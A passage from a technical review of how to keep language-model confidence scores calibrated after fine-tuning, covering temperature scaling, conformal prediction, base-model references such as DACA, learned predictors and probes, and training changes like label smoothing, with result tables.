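The instruction data had nothing to do with the tests, so a team could use this method without labelling any answers from its own task. But the comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the single temperature was fitted to the same general instructions. A temperature fitted to labelled questions from each test would have done better. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) separates calibration on the next token from calibration on answers to questions, and a temperature that calibrates next-token predictions may not calibrate answers.

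For Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, the per-token method lowered ECE from 0.150 to 0.061 but left the Brier score at 0.200. Better calibration should have lowered the Brier score too, so the confidence scores must have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A single temperature reached almost the same ECE (0.065) with a better Brier score of 0.185.

### What the labels cost

Anyone who relies on a corrected score should check it on answers not used in the fitting. By the earlier formula, estimating an error rate to within five percentage points takes about 138 labelled answers for a rate of 10%, 246 for 20%, and 384 for 50%, the worst case. At five minutes per answer, 246 labels take about 20 hours. A two-point margin would take far more labels, about 860 for a rate of 10%, but a five-point margin is wide when the target is 10%.

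Much of the labelling need not be repeated. If the labels are reference answers, such as the correct dose or the right refund period, they remain valid when the model changes. The team can run the new model on the same questions, mark its answers automatically and fit a new temperature within the hour. Fresh labels are needed only for changed outputs that a person has to judge, such as summaries. Being able to reuse labels is the best argument for recalibration over a robust score. Reuse requires keeping the labelled questions out of every fine-tuning set, because a model trained on them will be more accurate on them than on new ones.

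### Conformal prediction

Fresh labels can also support a formal guarantee. Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible answers, and the set contains the right one at least as often as the user asked for. For multiple-choice questions and a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. Take 99 labelled questions and record the probability that the model gives to the right option in each.
2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and find the 90th. Suppose it is 0.15.
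3. For a new question, return every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the probability the model gives its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the set includes the right option. This guarantee holds for any model, even with a bad score, but a bad score may produce sets that contain nearly every option.

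The 90% is an average over all questions, so sets could contain the right answer 98% of the time on easy questions and 70% on hard ones. The guarantee also doesn't turn the score into the probability that a particular answer is correct. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) note in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* that methods of this family generally do not address that problem.

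Fine-tuning breaks the guarantee if the team keeps the old threshold. Sharpening might push the right option below 0.15 on 25% of questions instead of 10%, and the sets would then contain it only 75% of the time. The team can restore the guarantee by running the tuned model on the labelled questions and finding a new threshold, unless the model was trained on those questions. If it was, it may give their right answers probabilities near 1, which would make the new threshold far too strict for questions it has not seen. A change in what users ask also breaks the guarantee, and rerunning the model on the old questions cannot restore it.

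### The base model as a reference

Several methods do without labels by using the base model, which is often better calibrated than its tuned successor. The obvious approach is to choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. If p_i is the base model's probability for option i and q_i(τ) the tuned model's after scaling, one would minimise the average of

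Σ_i p_i × log( p_i / q_i(τ) )

over unlabelled questions. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, show that this makes the tuned model underconfident, and that the cause is the questions on which the two models choose different answers. Take a question with two options. The tuned model chooses A with a probability of 0.95, while the base model gives A only 0.3. No temperature can bring the tuned model's first choice below 0.5, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which makes the options equally probable. Every question like this pulls the temperature upwards. (Luo and colleagues state the result for any number of options. With more than two it has exceptions, because the base model's favourite may be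 a close second for the tuned model, and then a finite temperature fits best.)

The base model's probabilities are also the wrong target on questions where the two models disagree, because they reflect how often the base model's own answer is right. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the tuned model is right 60% of the time and the base model 25%. If the tuned model's average confidence across all questions matches that of a perfectly calibrated base model, it is too low by 0.2 × 0.35, or 7 percentage points.

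Their method, DACA, therefore leaves the disagreements out:

1. Run both models on unlabelled multiple-choice questions.
2. Keep the questions on which they choose the same option.
3. Find the temperature that minimises the divergence on those questions.
4. Apply it to all of the tuned model's answers.

For Gemma 3 12B, DACA lowered average ECE across the 57 subjects of MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling with labels reached 9.7%, though with only a small validation set for each subject. The two methods were again nearly equal on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, where they lowered ECE for Llama 3 70B from 19.8% to 3.5% and 3.6%. DACA also worked after each successive round of training on Llama 3.1 8B. ECE on MedMCQA was 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning, and about 25% after preference training and again after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. DACA lowered these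 figures to between 4.6% and 6.0%.

Calibrating with labels worked much better than DACA for a model specialised in mathematics. On MathQA, ECE for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 15.2% to 7.5% with DACA and to 3.0% with labels. Specialised models are also the most likely to have surpassed the base model that DACA uses as a reference.

The reference can be a base model other than the one the tuned model was trained from. Luo and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's confidence on MedMCQA using three small base models from other developers. Its ECE fell from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%, depending on the reference, and was lowest with the best-calibrated one.

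Because DACA leaves out disagreements, it fits its temperature on questions that tend to be easier, since two models are more likely to agree on those, and then applies it to the hard questions too. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, keep the disagreements but give each one a weight that depends on how much support the tuned model's answer gets from its base model and other pre-trained models. This produced a lower average ECE than using agreements alone in nearly every configuration they tested on MedMCQA and MathQA.

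### Longer answers

DACA needs a list of options. To apply it to open questions, one has to turn them into yes-or-no questions about whether the model's answer is right. Tan and colleagues use the base model more directly. They give the tuned model's answer to the base model, and take as confidence the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens:

confidence = (1/L) × Σ_t P_base(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

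This requires running the base model for every answer. To avoid that, they train a linear map that estimates the base model's final activations from the tuned model's, and pass the result through the base model's output layer. They train the map on the two models' activations for the same questions and answers, so this doesn't need labels either.

The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows how much the benefit varies between datasets:

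| Dataset | Own probabilities | Base model | Linear map | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Recalibrating against the base model works nearly as well as using labels on TriviaQA and MMLU. On the other three datasets it removes about half of the error, and what remains is too large for a fixed threshold. The linear map had almost the same ECE whether it was tested on the dataset it was trained on or on a different one, whereas the temperature fitted with labels transferred badly. But the linear map's error was large on three of the datasets even without a change of dataset, so this advantage alone doesn't make it the better choice.

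Tan and colleagues limit their claims to factual questions and did not test long texts or complex reasoning. Zollo and colleagues found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for reasoning models. This may be because a long chain of reasoning looks unlike most of the text a base model was trained on.

### Agreement in place of labels

Zollo and colleagues instead use the tuned model's agreement with itself. They sample two responses to each unlabelled question and record 1 if the final answers match and 0 otherwise. One result is a poor estimate of the model's consistency on that question, but the average over many questions with similar token probabilities shows how consistent the model usually is at that probability level.

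They then fit a non-decreasing curve from token probability to agreement. Suppose four equally sized groups, in order of rising probability, have agreement rates of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. The middle two are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both their average, 0.55. Once the curve is fitted, the model needs to generate only one response per question.

Across 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, this lowered the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069. The method's guarantee covers consistency, not correctness, and holds only for new questions from the same source. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the curve on one mathematics dataset and used it on another, average ECE was 0.140, higher than the 0.101 for the uncorrected probabilities.

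Fine-tuning can also make a model's consistency a poor guide to its correctness. This method would report a confidence of 1.0 for the earlier model that always gives the same answer and is right 60% of the time.

### What a single curve cannot repair

In the same experiment, AUROC went from 0.655 to 0.647. The correction repaired the scale of the score and did nothing for its order. Like the halving of confidences in the earlier example, any increasing correction leaves the ranking, and therefore AUROC and PRR, unchanged. (The small fall comes from merged groups, which turn some differences into ties.)

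A stable threshold is of limited use when the score barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a tuned model is right 70% of the time, and its score splits its answers into one group that is right 72% of the time and another that is right 68% of the time. Perfect recalibration changes their scores to 0.72 and 0.68. Both scores are accurate, but a company that needs answers with at least a 90% chance of being right can't use either group.

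Published tests of selective answering can hide this. Luo, Wang and colleagues, like Tan and colleagues, show that answers above a fixed confidence threshold are more accurate after correction. But lowering every confidence also raises this accuracy, even when the answers stay in the same order, because fewer of them pass the threshold. A fair comparison would accept the same number of answers before and after correction.

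One reply is that fine-tuning may often preserve the ranking of answers by confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* compared the last epoch of fine-tuning with the first and found that hardly any of the falls in PRR were statistically significant, though it may have lacked the data to detect smaller losses. If fine-tuning mostly damages the scale, recalibration would repair most of the damage.

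The other reply is that a correction can change the order if it uses more than the final score. Dividing the logits by a temperature can therefore reorder questions that have more than two options. In the earlier example, where doubling the logits reversed the order of two questions, a temperature of 2 restores the original probabilities and order. Per-token temperatures and the base model's confidence in an answer can also reorder answers, but there is little evidence that they improve the order. On TriviaQA, the base model's confidence and temperature scaling with labels had similar ECE and Brier scores within 0.01 of each other for all three models that Tan and colleagues tested, so the two methods probably rank answers about equally well.

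### When the base model is a poor reference

A base-model reference is weakest on tasks the base model could not do, and people fine-tune models to do such tasks. Suppose a company trains a model on its internal product codes and tests it with four-option questions. The base model has never seen the codes, so it gives each option about 0.25. It is well calibrated, because it is right a quarter of the time. The tuned model is right 90% of the time, but scoring its answers with the base model gives them a confidence of about 0.25. DACA does hardly better, because the two models agree only by chance, on about a quarter of the questions, and the base model's confidence on those is barely above 0.25. The fitted temperature therefore lowers the tuned model's confidence to roughly the same level.

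An error in this direction is at least cautious, because the company would send too many good answers for checking but wouldn't send bad ones to users. The base model can also catch damage that no ordinary score would detect. In the earlier example, fine-tuning swaps the probabilities of two options on every question. A base model that gave its own answer a probability of 0.8 gives the swapped answer 0.2, which is correct if the base model was calibrated. DACA would find no questions on which the two models agree, so it could not fit a temperature, and that failure would be a useful warning of the damage.

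So whether this works depends on which model is usually right when they disagree, and unlabelled data cannot show that. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), which proposes another label-free method based on a calibrated reference, recommends using it only when prior knowledge or a test supports the choice of reference. It suggests using a small labelled set to check that choice.

The GPT-4o result suggests a better reference for a team that fine-tunes repeatedly: last month's tuned model, recalibrated with labels. That model has already been trained on the product codes. Nobody appears to have tested this approach, and errors could build up from month to month. About 250 labelled answers would be enough to detect a large error, and if the team found one, it could use the same answers to fit a temperature directly.

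## Scores learned from a record of right and wrong answers

A team can record a model's questions and answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a predictor to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The team does not have to guess in advance which influences distort a score, because the predictor can use any pattern in the record. The predictor can also change how the answers are ranked, whereas recalibration, such as fitting a temperature, does little to improve the ranking.

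The drawback of a learned score is that its record describes only one model. Fine-tuning changes which questions the model answers correctly, as well as the probabilities and activations that the predictor uses. The score is therefore robust only if the patterns it learned from the original model still hold for the fine-tuned one.

### Learning to weigh token probabilities

Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Not Design, Learn*, give an example of an influence that few people would put in a formula. When Llama 2 7B Chat answered trivia questions, it was about as accurate on dates as on people's names, but it gave dates higher probabilities. Their score, LARS, replaces the average of the token probabilities with a small language model of 125 million parameters, trained as follows:

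1. Sample six answers to each question and have GPT-3.5 mark them right or wrong.
2. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into ranges that each contain an equal share of the recorded token probabilities.
3. Give the small model the question and the answer, with a marker after each answer token for the range of its probability.
4. Train it to produce a higher number for right answers than for wrong ones.

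LARS uses the words as well as the probabilities, so it can learn that some tokens matter more than others. In the earlier refund example, fine-tuning raised the score of a wrong answer by making its routine words more probable. If a predictor had learned to give most of the weight to the number of days, its score for that answer would barely change.

On trivia questions, LARS had a higher AUROC than average log probability, semantic entropy with five samples, and a probe trained on the same amount of labelled data. All the models in this comparison are chat versions:

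| Model | Average log probability | Semantic entropy | Probe on activations | LARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.697 | 0.795 | 0.741 | 0.851 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.655 | 0.800 | 0.757 | 0.846 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.748 | 0.835 | 0.736 | 0.872 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.722 | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.844 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.628 | 0.749 | 0.658 | 0.819 |

The probe did worse than semantic entropy for every model, although semantic entropy needs no labels, and for Llama 3 it did worse even than average log probability. Using labels therefore does not guarantee a better score. LARS, however, outperformed the best formula in the comparison with just 1,000 labelled questions.

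Fine-tuning could still make LARS less reliable, because the limits of its probability ranges were set using the old model. Suppose the top range starts at 0.95 and a quarter of the tokens in the record fell within it. If fine-tuning sharpens the model's probabilities so that 80% of tokens are above 0.95, LARS receives the same marker for most tokens and loses much of its information.

Yaldiz and colleagues tested transfer between different chat models, but not between a model and its fine-tuned successor. When they trained LARS on one model's answers and used it on another's, AUROC was 0.002 to 0.041 lower than when they trained it on the second model's own answers. Changing the kind of question lowered AUROC more. On school arithmetic, AUROC was 0.08 to 0.15 lower when they trained LARS on trivia questions instead of arithmetic. For Llama 3, the version trained on trivia had an AUROC of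 0.684, no better than average log probability (0.686). A company that fine-tunes a model for a new purpose often changes both the model and the kind of question, so the loss measured between chat models probably understates the loss it would see.

### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy, which may help explain why a learned score works less well on unfamiliar questions. They tested 10 open models on five multiple-choice datasets, one on medicine (MedMCQA), two on academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and two on arithmetic. The academic and arithmetic pairs each had one version with 4 answer options and one with 10.

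They split each dataset by topic. For example, they trained on 18 medical categories and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases. The arithmetic test was much closer to its training data. The models trained on simple addition and subtraction and on harder calculations of every kind, including multiplication, and were tested on multiplication by a single digit.

Yax and colleagues had each model predict its accuracy on a question before answering, and defined accuracy as the probability that the original model gave to the right option. They added LoRA adapters and a probe at the end of the network, and trained both to predict this accuracy. The adapted network can no longer answer questions, so users would need to switch the adapters off to get the answer and on to get the confidence.

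Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test topics. After training, the probe's prediction had a correlation of 0.73, and the improvement held for every model and dataset. An untrained probe gives arbitrary values, so the baseline is stated confidence instead. Some of the increase may therefore come from reading activations instead of asking for a number, rather than from training.

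Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with how concentrated the original model's probability was:

consistency = 1 − (entropy over the options / log of the number of options)

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88, whether or not the favoured option is right. But the model's accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A confidence score that follows consistency will be about 0.88 in both cases, so it will not show when the model is wrong.

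On medical questions, the trained models' confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. On four-option arithmetic, confidence instead followed accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency.

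To see how far this depends on the training data, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets. The table gives the average correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with consistency. A positive number means that confidence followed accuracy more closely. In a second experiment they placed the probe in the middle of the network:

| Training questions | Test questions | Probe at the end | Probe in the middle |
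|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

Arithmetic training taught the models to predict their accuracy at arithmetic, but on other questions their confidence followed consistency. Yax and colleagues attribute this to distance from the training data. They measured the distance from each of 38,581 test questions to its 100 nearest training questions, and found that confidence leaned further towards consistency as that distance increased (correlation 0.49).

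Arithmetic may account for much of that correlation. With the probe in the middle of the network, confidence no longer followed accuracy more closely on arithmetic, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07. In the other subjects, the probe at the end learned to predict accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but only late in training, and it did less well on the held-out topics. It had apparently memorised which questions the model got wrong. The evidence that learned confidence can follow accuracy on new questions therefore comes mainly from arithmetic, which is a narrow kind of question.

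A confidence of 0.8 should mean the same thing everywhere, but it does not if the score follows accuracy near the training data and consistency elsewhere. Either behavior also causes problems after fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's accuracy on product questions from 40% to 90%. A predictor that has learned the old accuracy of each topic will still give product questions a confidence of about 0.4. A predictor that follows consistency will report higher confidence when the tuned model becomes surer of its answers, even if those answers are wrong.

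Consistency is also easy to measure without training. On multiple-choice questions, it can be computed directly from the option probabilities, so a learned score that only tracks consistency adds little to an ordinary score.

### Models trained to state their confidence

Training can also improve the confidence that a model expresses in its text, which users can read without access to activations or probabilities. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B in this way:

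1. Sample several answers to each training question and find the share that match the most frequent answer.
2. Convert this share into a target confidence, using the accuracy of all training questions with a similar share.
3. Add a little noise to the target, so that the model doesn't memorise a few fixed values.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the most frequent answer together with the target confidence.

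The trained model needs only one response to produce a confidence, so the cost of sampling falls on the training alone.

On new questions from the training subjects, ECE for GPT-4.1 mini fell by 0.57 on average and AUROC rose by 0.17. In school arithmetic, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy hardly changed, so better answers don't explain the gains. Both models also improved, but by less, on medical questions, legal questions and common misconceptions, none of which were in the training data.

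Steyvers and colleagues found that training models to state their confidence as a number did not reliably help them pick which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on the comparison did not reliably improve the stated confidence either, though training on both tasks produced broader gains. If the models used the same internal estimate for both tasks, training on one should have helped with the other. A team should therefore test the exact form of confidence it plans to use.

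This method also misses consistent errors, because its targets depend on agreement between samples. Suppose that on each of 100 questions the model gives the same answer in nine of ten samples, and that this answer is right for 70 of the questions. All 100 questions get a target of about 0.7, including the 30 where the repeated answer is wrong. The model can learn its overall accuracy on such questions perfectly without learning which answers are right.

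A model's ability to state its confidence is stored in its weights, so later fine-tuning for another purpose may damage it. A separate predictor stays intact, though its inputs change. Adding confidence examples to the later fine-tuning might prevent the damage, but that is one of the methods that change the training itself.

### Which signals matter after fine-tuning

A predictor that combines several confidence scores might be more robust than one based on a single score, if each score stays about as informative after fine-tuning as it was before. *Stability Evaluation of Confidence Features Across Model and Data Variants* (2026) tested this on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct before and after fine-tuning on questions about procurement (how organisations buy goods and services). For each combination of model and data, the study trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict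 how another language model would judge an answer. The inputs were seven confidence measures based on five responses to each question.

The table shows how much each measure contributed to the forest's predictions:

| Measure | Procurement, before | Procurement, after | Trivia, before | Trivia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of responses | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Variance of that similarity | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
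| Share of responses in the largest group | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Average token probability | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Token entropy | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Stated confidence | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled the weight on average similarity, even for trivia questions, which were unrelated to the fine-tuning. The differences are statistically significant, but these weights are not a reliable indication of what changed. When two measures are closely related, a forest can use either one, and the weight may shift between them without much effect on its predictions. On procurement questions, the correlation between average similarity and its variance was zero before tuning and −0.62 after.

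Simple correlations give clearer evidence of a change. On procurement questions, the correlation between average similarity and judged quality rose from 0.12 before fine-tuning to 0.35 after it, so a predictor fitted beforehand would have given similarity too little weight. After fine-tuning, average token probability was almost uncorrelated with judged quality (0.007). The study attributes this to training that pushes probabilities towards 1, but average token probability on procurement questions fell from 0.79 to 0.55, which fits that explanation poorly.

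The study is small. It tested one model of a billion parameters on several hundred procurement questions and used another model to rate quality. It also fitted a new forest for each combination, so it shows that the best weights changed but not how much worse the old forest would have done on the tuned model.

### Moving a probe to the fine-tuned model

The most direct test is to fit a probe on one model and use it on the fine-tuned successor without refitting. A linear probe computes the log odds that an answer is right from the activations h, a list of weights w and a constant b:

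log odds = w · h + b

If fine-tuning changes the activations for an answer from h to h + δ, the log odds change by w · δ. When this change is the same for every answer, the ranking stays the same, but a fixed threshold no longer selects the same answers. For example, if w · δ is 1, a score of 0.60 becomes 0.80. When the change varies between answers, the ranking can change too. A probe therefore transfers well if fine-tuning mostly moves the activations in directions perpendicular to w.

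Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran such a test with Llama 3.1 8B and two versions trained from it, one with supervised fine-tuning only and the finished Instruct model. They used sets of simple statements from earlier research, each clearly true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The weights of their probe are the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. They fitted the probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table gives the percentage of statements classified correctly by a probe fitted on the tuned model itself and by one fitted on the base model:

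| Statements about | SFT model, own probe | SFT model, base probe | Instruct model, own probe | Instruct model, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animals | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical elements | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Assorted facts | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

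On average, the base model's probe was better by 0.7 percentage points on the SFT model and 0.6 on the Instruct model. Its largest shortfall was 2.3 points. Tests on Mistral 7B gave similar results. This is good evidence that a direction for truth can persist through ordinary instruction tuning.

The same study found that a direction for refusing harmful requests did not transfer from the base model to the Instruct model. The Instruct model refused 98% of such requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the activations reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. Developers use instruction tuning to teach refusal, but they have little reason to change what a model represents about cities. A company that fine-tunes a model on its products is changing the knowledge that a probe would be used to check, so the result for refusal may be as relevant as the result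 for truth.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a paper on models fine-tuned to play characters, provides a second test. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared a truth probe fitted on the original model with probes refitted on each of 30 fine-tuned versions. The old and new weights were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Each refitted probe was also about 96% accurate in cross-validation. The average scores on 14,400 other statements nevertheless differed:

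| | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Fine-tuned models | −1.242 | −1.606 |

If these scores are log odds, the fine-tuned models' averages correspond to probabilities of about 22% with the original probe and 17% with the refitted ones. Changing the probe shifted the scores by about as much as changing the model did. A threshold may therefore not keep its meaning even when the probes' weights are nearly parallel, and the averages alone aren't enough to tell whether the ranking was preserved.

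Both tests used statements supplied by researchers, while a confidence score has to work on the model's own answers. This matters because a model's mistakes are often falsehoods it has learned as facts. A probe may separate "Paris is in France" from "Seattle is in France" almost perfectly because the model has learned where both cities are, but fail on a falsehood the model has learned as firmly as a truth. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors are impossible to detect from inside the model. Their experiment included two base models and their tuned versions, but they trained a separate probe for each model, so it doesn't show whether a probe for a model's own accuracy would transfer from a base model to its tuned version.

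Refitting the probe doesn't always help either. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on question answering. They then trained probes on the tuned models' activations to predict whether an answer was right, with mixed results, while several ordinary scores improved. For Llama 3.2 3B on trivia questions, the AUROC of output probability rose from 0.815 to an average of 0.880 with three kinds of low-rank adapter, although accuracy rose by only a few percentage points. Full fine-tuning produced the same general pattern. The models were trained for a single epoch and tested on questions much like their training data, which probably favoured the ordinary scores. But the result contradicts the idea that activations must hold a steadier signal than outputs.

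### A separate model as judge

A judge can score an answer using only the text of the question and answer, without the model's activations or probabilities. Sharpening can't affect the judge's scores unless it also changes the text. The judge could even detect the earlier case in which fine-tuning swaps every pair of answers, as long as it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Yaldiz and colleagues tested a small judge that sees only text by removing the probabilities from LARS's input. On Llama 2 7B's answers to trivia questions, AUROC was 0.750 with the text alone, 0.721 with the probabilities alone, and 0.851 with both. With 125 million parameters, the judge is too small to store the answers to most trivia questions. It has probably learned which kinds of question Llama 2 tends to get wrong, and those patterns go out of date when fine-tuning changes what the model is good at.

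A judge that knows the facts would be more likely to stay reliable. But Yaldiz and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind trained judges as large as 70 billion parameters on data prepared by human experts, which would be costly for most teams. Such a judge would also need to know at least as much about a company's products as the tuned model does. Like the base-model reference, it would therefore be least useful on the material that fine-tuning was meant to teach.

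### The cost of refitting

A team with reference answers can reuse them to refit an old predictor, just as it would refit a temperature, so it matters less whether the predictor transfers. A linear probe takes little computing to train, though the team has to store the activations and may need to choose a different layer.

Learning a new score takes more labels than correcting an existing one, because a probe may have thousands of weights while a temperature is a single number. The number of wrong answers in the record matters more than its total size. If fine-tuning raises accuracy from 70% to 95%, a set of 1,000 questions yields 50 wrong answers instead of 300. Collecting 300 would then take about 6,000 labelled questions.

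## Changing the fine-tuning so that ordinary scores stay useful

Ordinary fine-tuning favours certainty even where uncertainty is warranted, so developers could correct the training objective itself, as *Position* recommends. If this worked, scores such as average log probability would stay informative after fine-tuning, and users could keep computing them the same way.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing makes the training target less extreme. In ordinary training the target token has a value of 1 and every other token 0. With a smoothing rate β and a vocabulary of K tokens, the target token has a value of 1 − β + β/K and every other token β/K. The push on the target token's logit is then

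(1 − β + β/K) − p(v)

If β is 0.1 and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the upward push on the probability disappears at about 0.90 and reverses above that, so further epochs can no longer drive it to 1.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned open models on three instruction datasets with and without smoothing. The table gives ECE on the exam questions of MMLU, without smoothing and then with it:

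| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. However, the benefit was smaller for Llama 3 models with one billion and three billion parameters. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model with a large vocabulary cannot concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident, so smoothing has little to correct. Yet Gemma 2 2B, which is also small and has an even larger vocabulary, gained the most. They attribute this partly to a cap on Gemma's logits, but I would be wary of an explanation that treats the largest gain as an exception.

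Overconfidence also extends beyond the tuning data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found overconfidence after instruction tuning in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in that data, and proposed label smoothing as a remedy.

Smoothing treats every target alike, whether the base model had learned the fact well or had never been trained on it. It can lower confidence overall, but it doesn't directly make right answers score higher than wrong ones. Huang and colleagues mainly report accuracy and calibration error, which don't show whether smoothing improves this ranking any more than a fitted temperature would.

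### Familiar and unfamiliar facts

Wu and colleagues made models more truthful by removing unfamiliar facts from the training data, but familiar facts may do more harm to calibration. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted multiple-choice science questions by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them. They then fine-tuned the model on six equal-sized mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar questions. Calibration got worse as the share of familiar questions rose.

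When the model trained on familiar questions, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. When it trained on unfamiliar questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Ranking was also worse after training on familiar questions, with an AUROC of 0.77 after 600 steps, compared with 0.85 for unfamiliar ones.

The two results can both be true, since Wu and colleagues did not test confidence, but they support opposite changes to the fine-tuning data. Removing unfamiliar facts raises the share of familiar ones, so the model could make fewer false claims but be more overconfident about the ones it still makes. Removing familiar examples is also risky. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on one dataset and got worse on another.

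A team could instead keep an unfamiliar fact and mark it as doubtful in the target text, for example with "probably". This might teach the model to express doubt in words. But training would still raise the probability of the tokens that state the fact, so the added word would not make average log probability more reliable.

Wang and colleagues keep all the examples but add a penalty on overconfidence, such as label smoothing, only for familiar ones. An example counts as familiar if its loss during training is below a threshold. The method sets this threshold using a small set of training examples, which it rechecks as the model learns. This quick loss test agreed with repeated questioning of the model about 99% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 84% on open ones. Accuracy was lower when they applied the penalty to every example or to a random selection.

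### Averaging several adapters

Many different sets of weights fit a small training set about equally well, and a model that uses only one of them will be too sure of its answers. An ensemble trains several adapters and averages their probabilities. Suppose three adapters answer a two-option question, and each gives 0.95 to one option. If all three give it to A, the average for A is 0.95. If one gives it to B instead, the average for A is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.05)/3, or 0.65. Averaging can therefore change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, which a single temperature cannot do on two-option questions.

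Bayesian versions of LoRA use the same idea without training every adapter separately. They estimate how plausible different adapter weights are, given the training data, and average the predictions over the plausible ones. An approximation that takes little compute is to apply dropout while the model answers.

Wang and colleagues compared several of these methods on Llama 3 8B with LoRA. The table gives ECE averaged over the five multiple-choice datasets they used for tuning, and ECE on psychology questions after tuning on the science questions:

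| Method | Five datasets | Psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.145 | 0.234 |
| Dropout, four samples | 0.126 | 0.204 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.101 | 0.188 |
| Smoothing on familiar examples only | 0.045 | 0.148 |

The ensemble also raised accuracy on the science questions from 84.8% to 88.0%. It has to compute every answer three times, though, and adapters trained on the same data from the same base model can make the same mistakes.

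Temperature scaling seems unusually weak here. It removed only about a fifth of the error on the datasets it was fitted to, but more than half in the tests by Luo, Wang and colleagues. The lead over recalibration may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

### A loss that targets uncertainty

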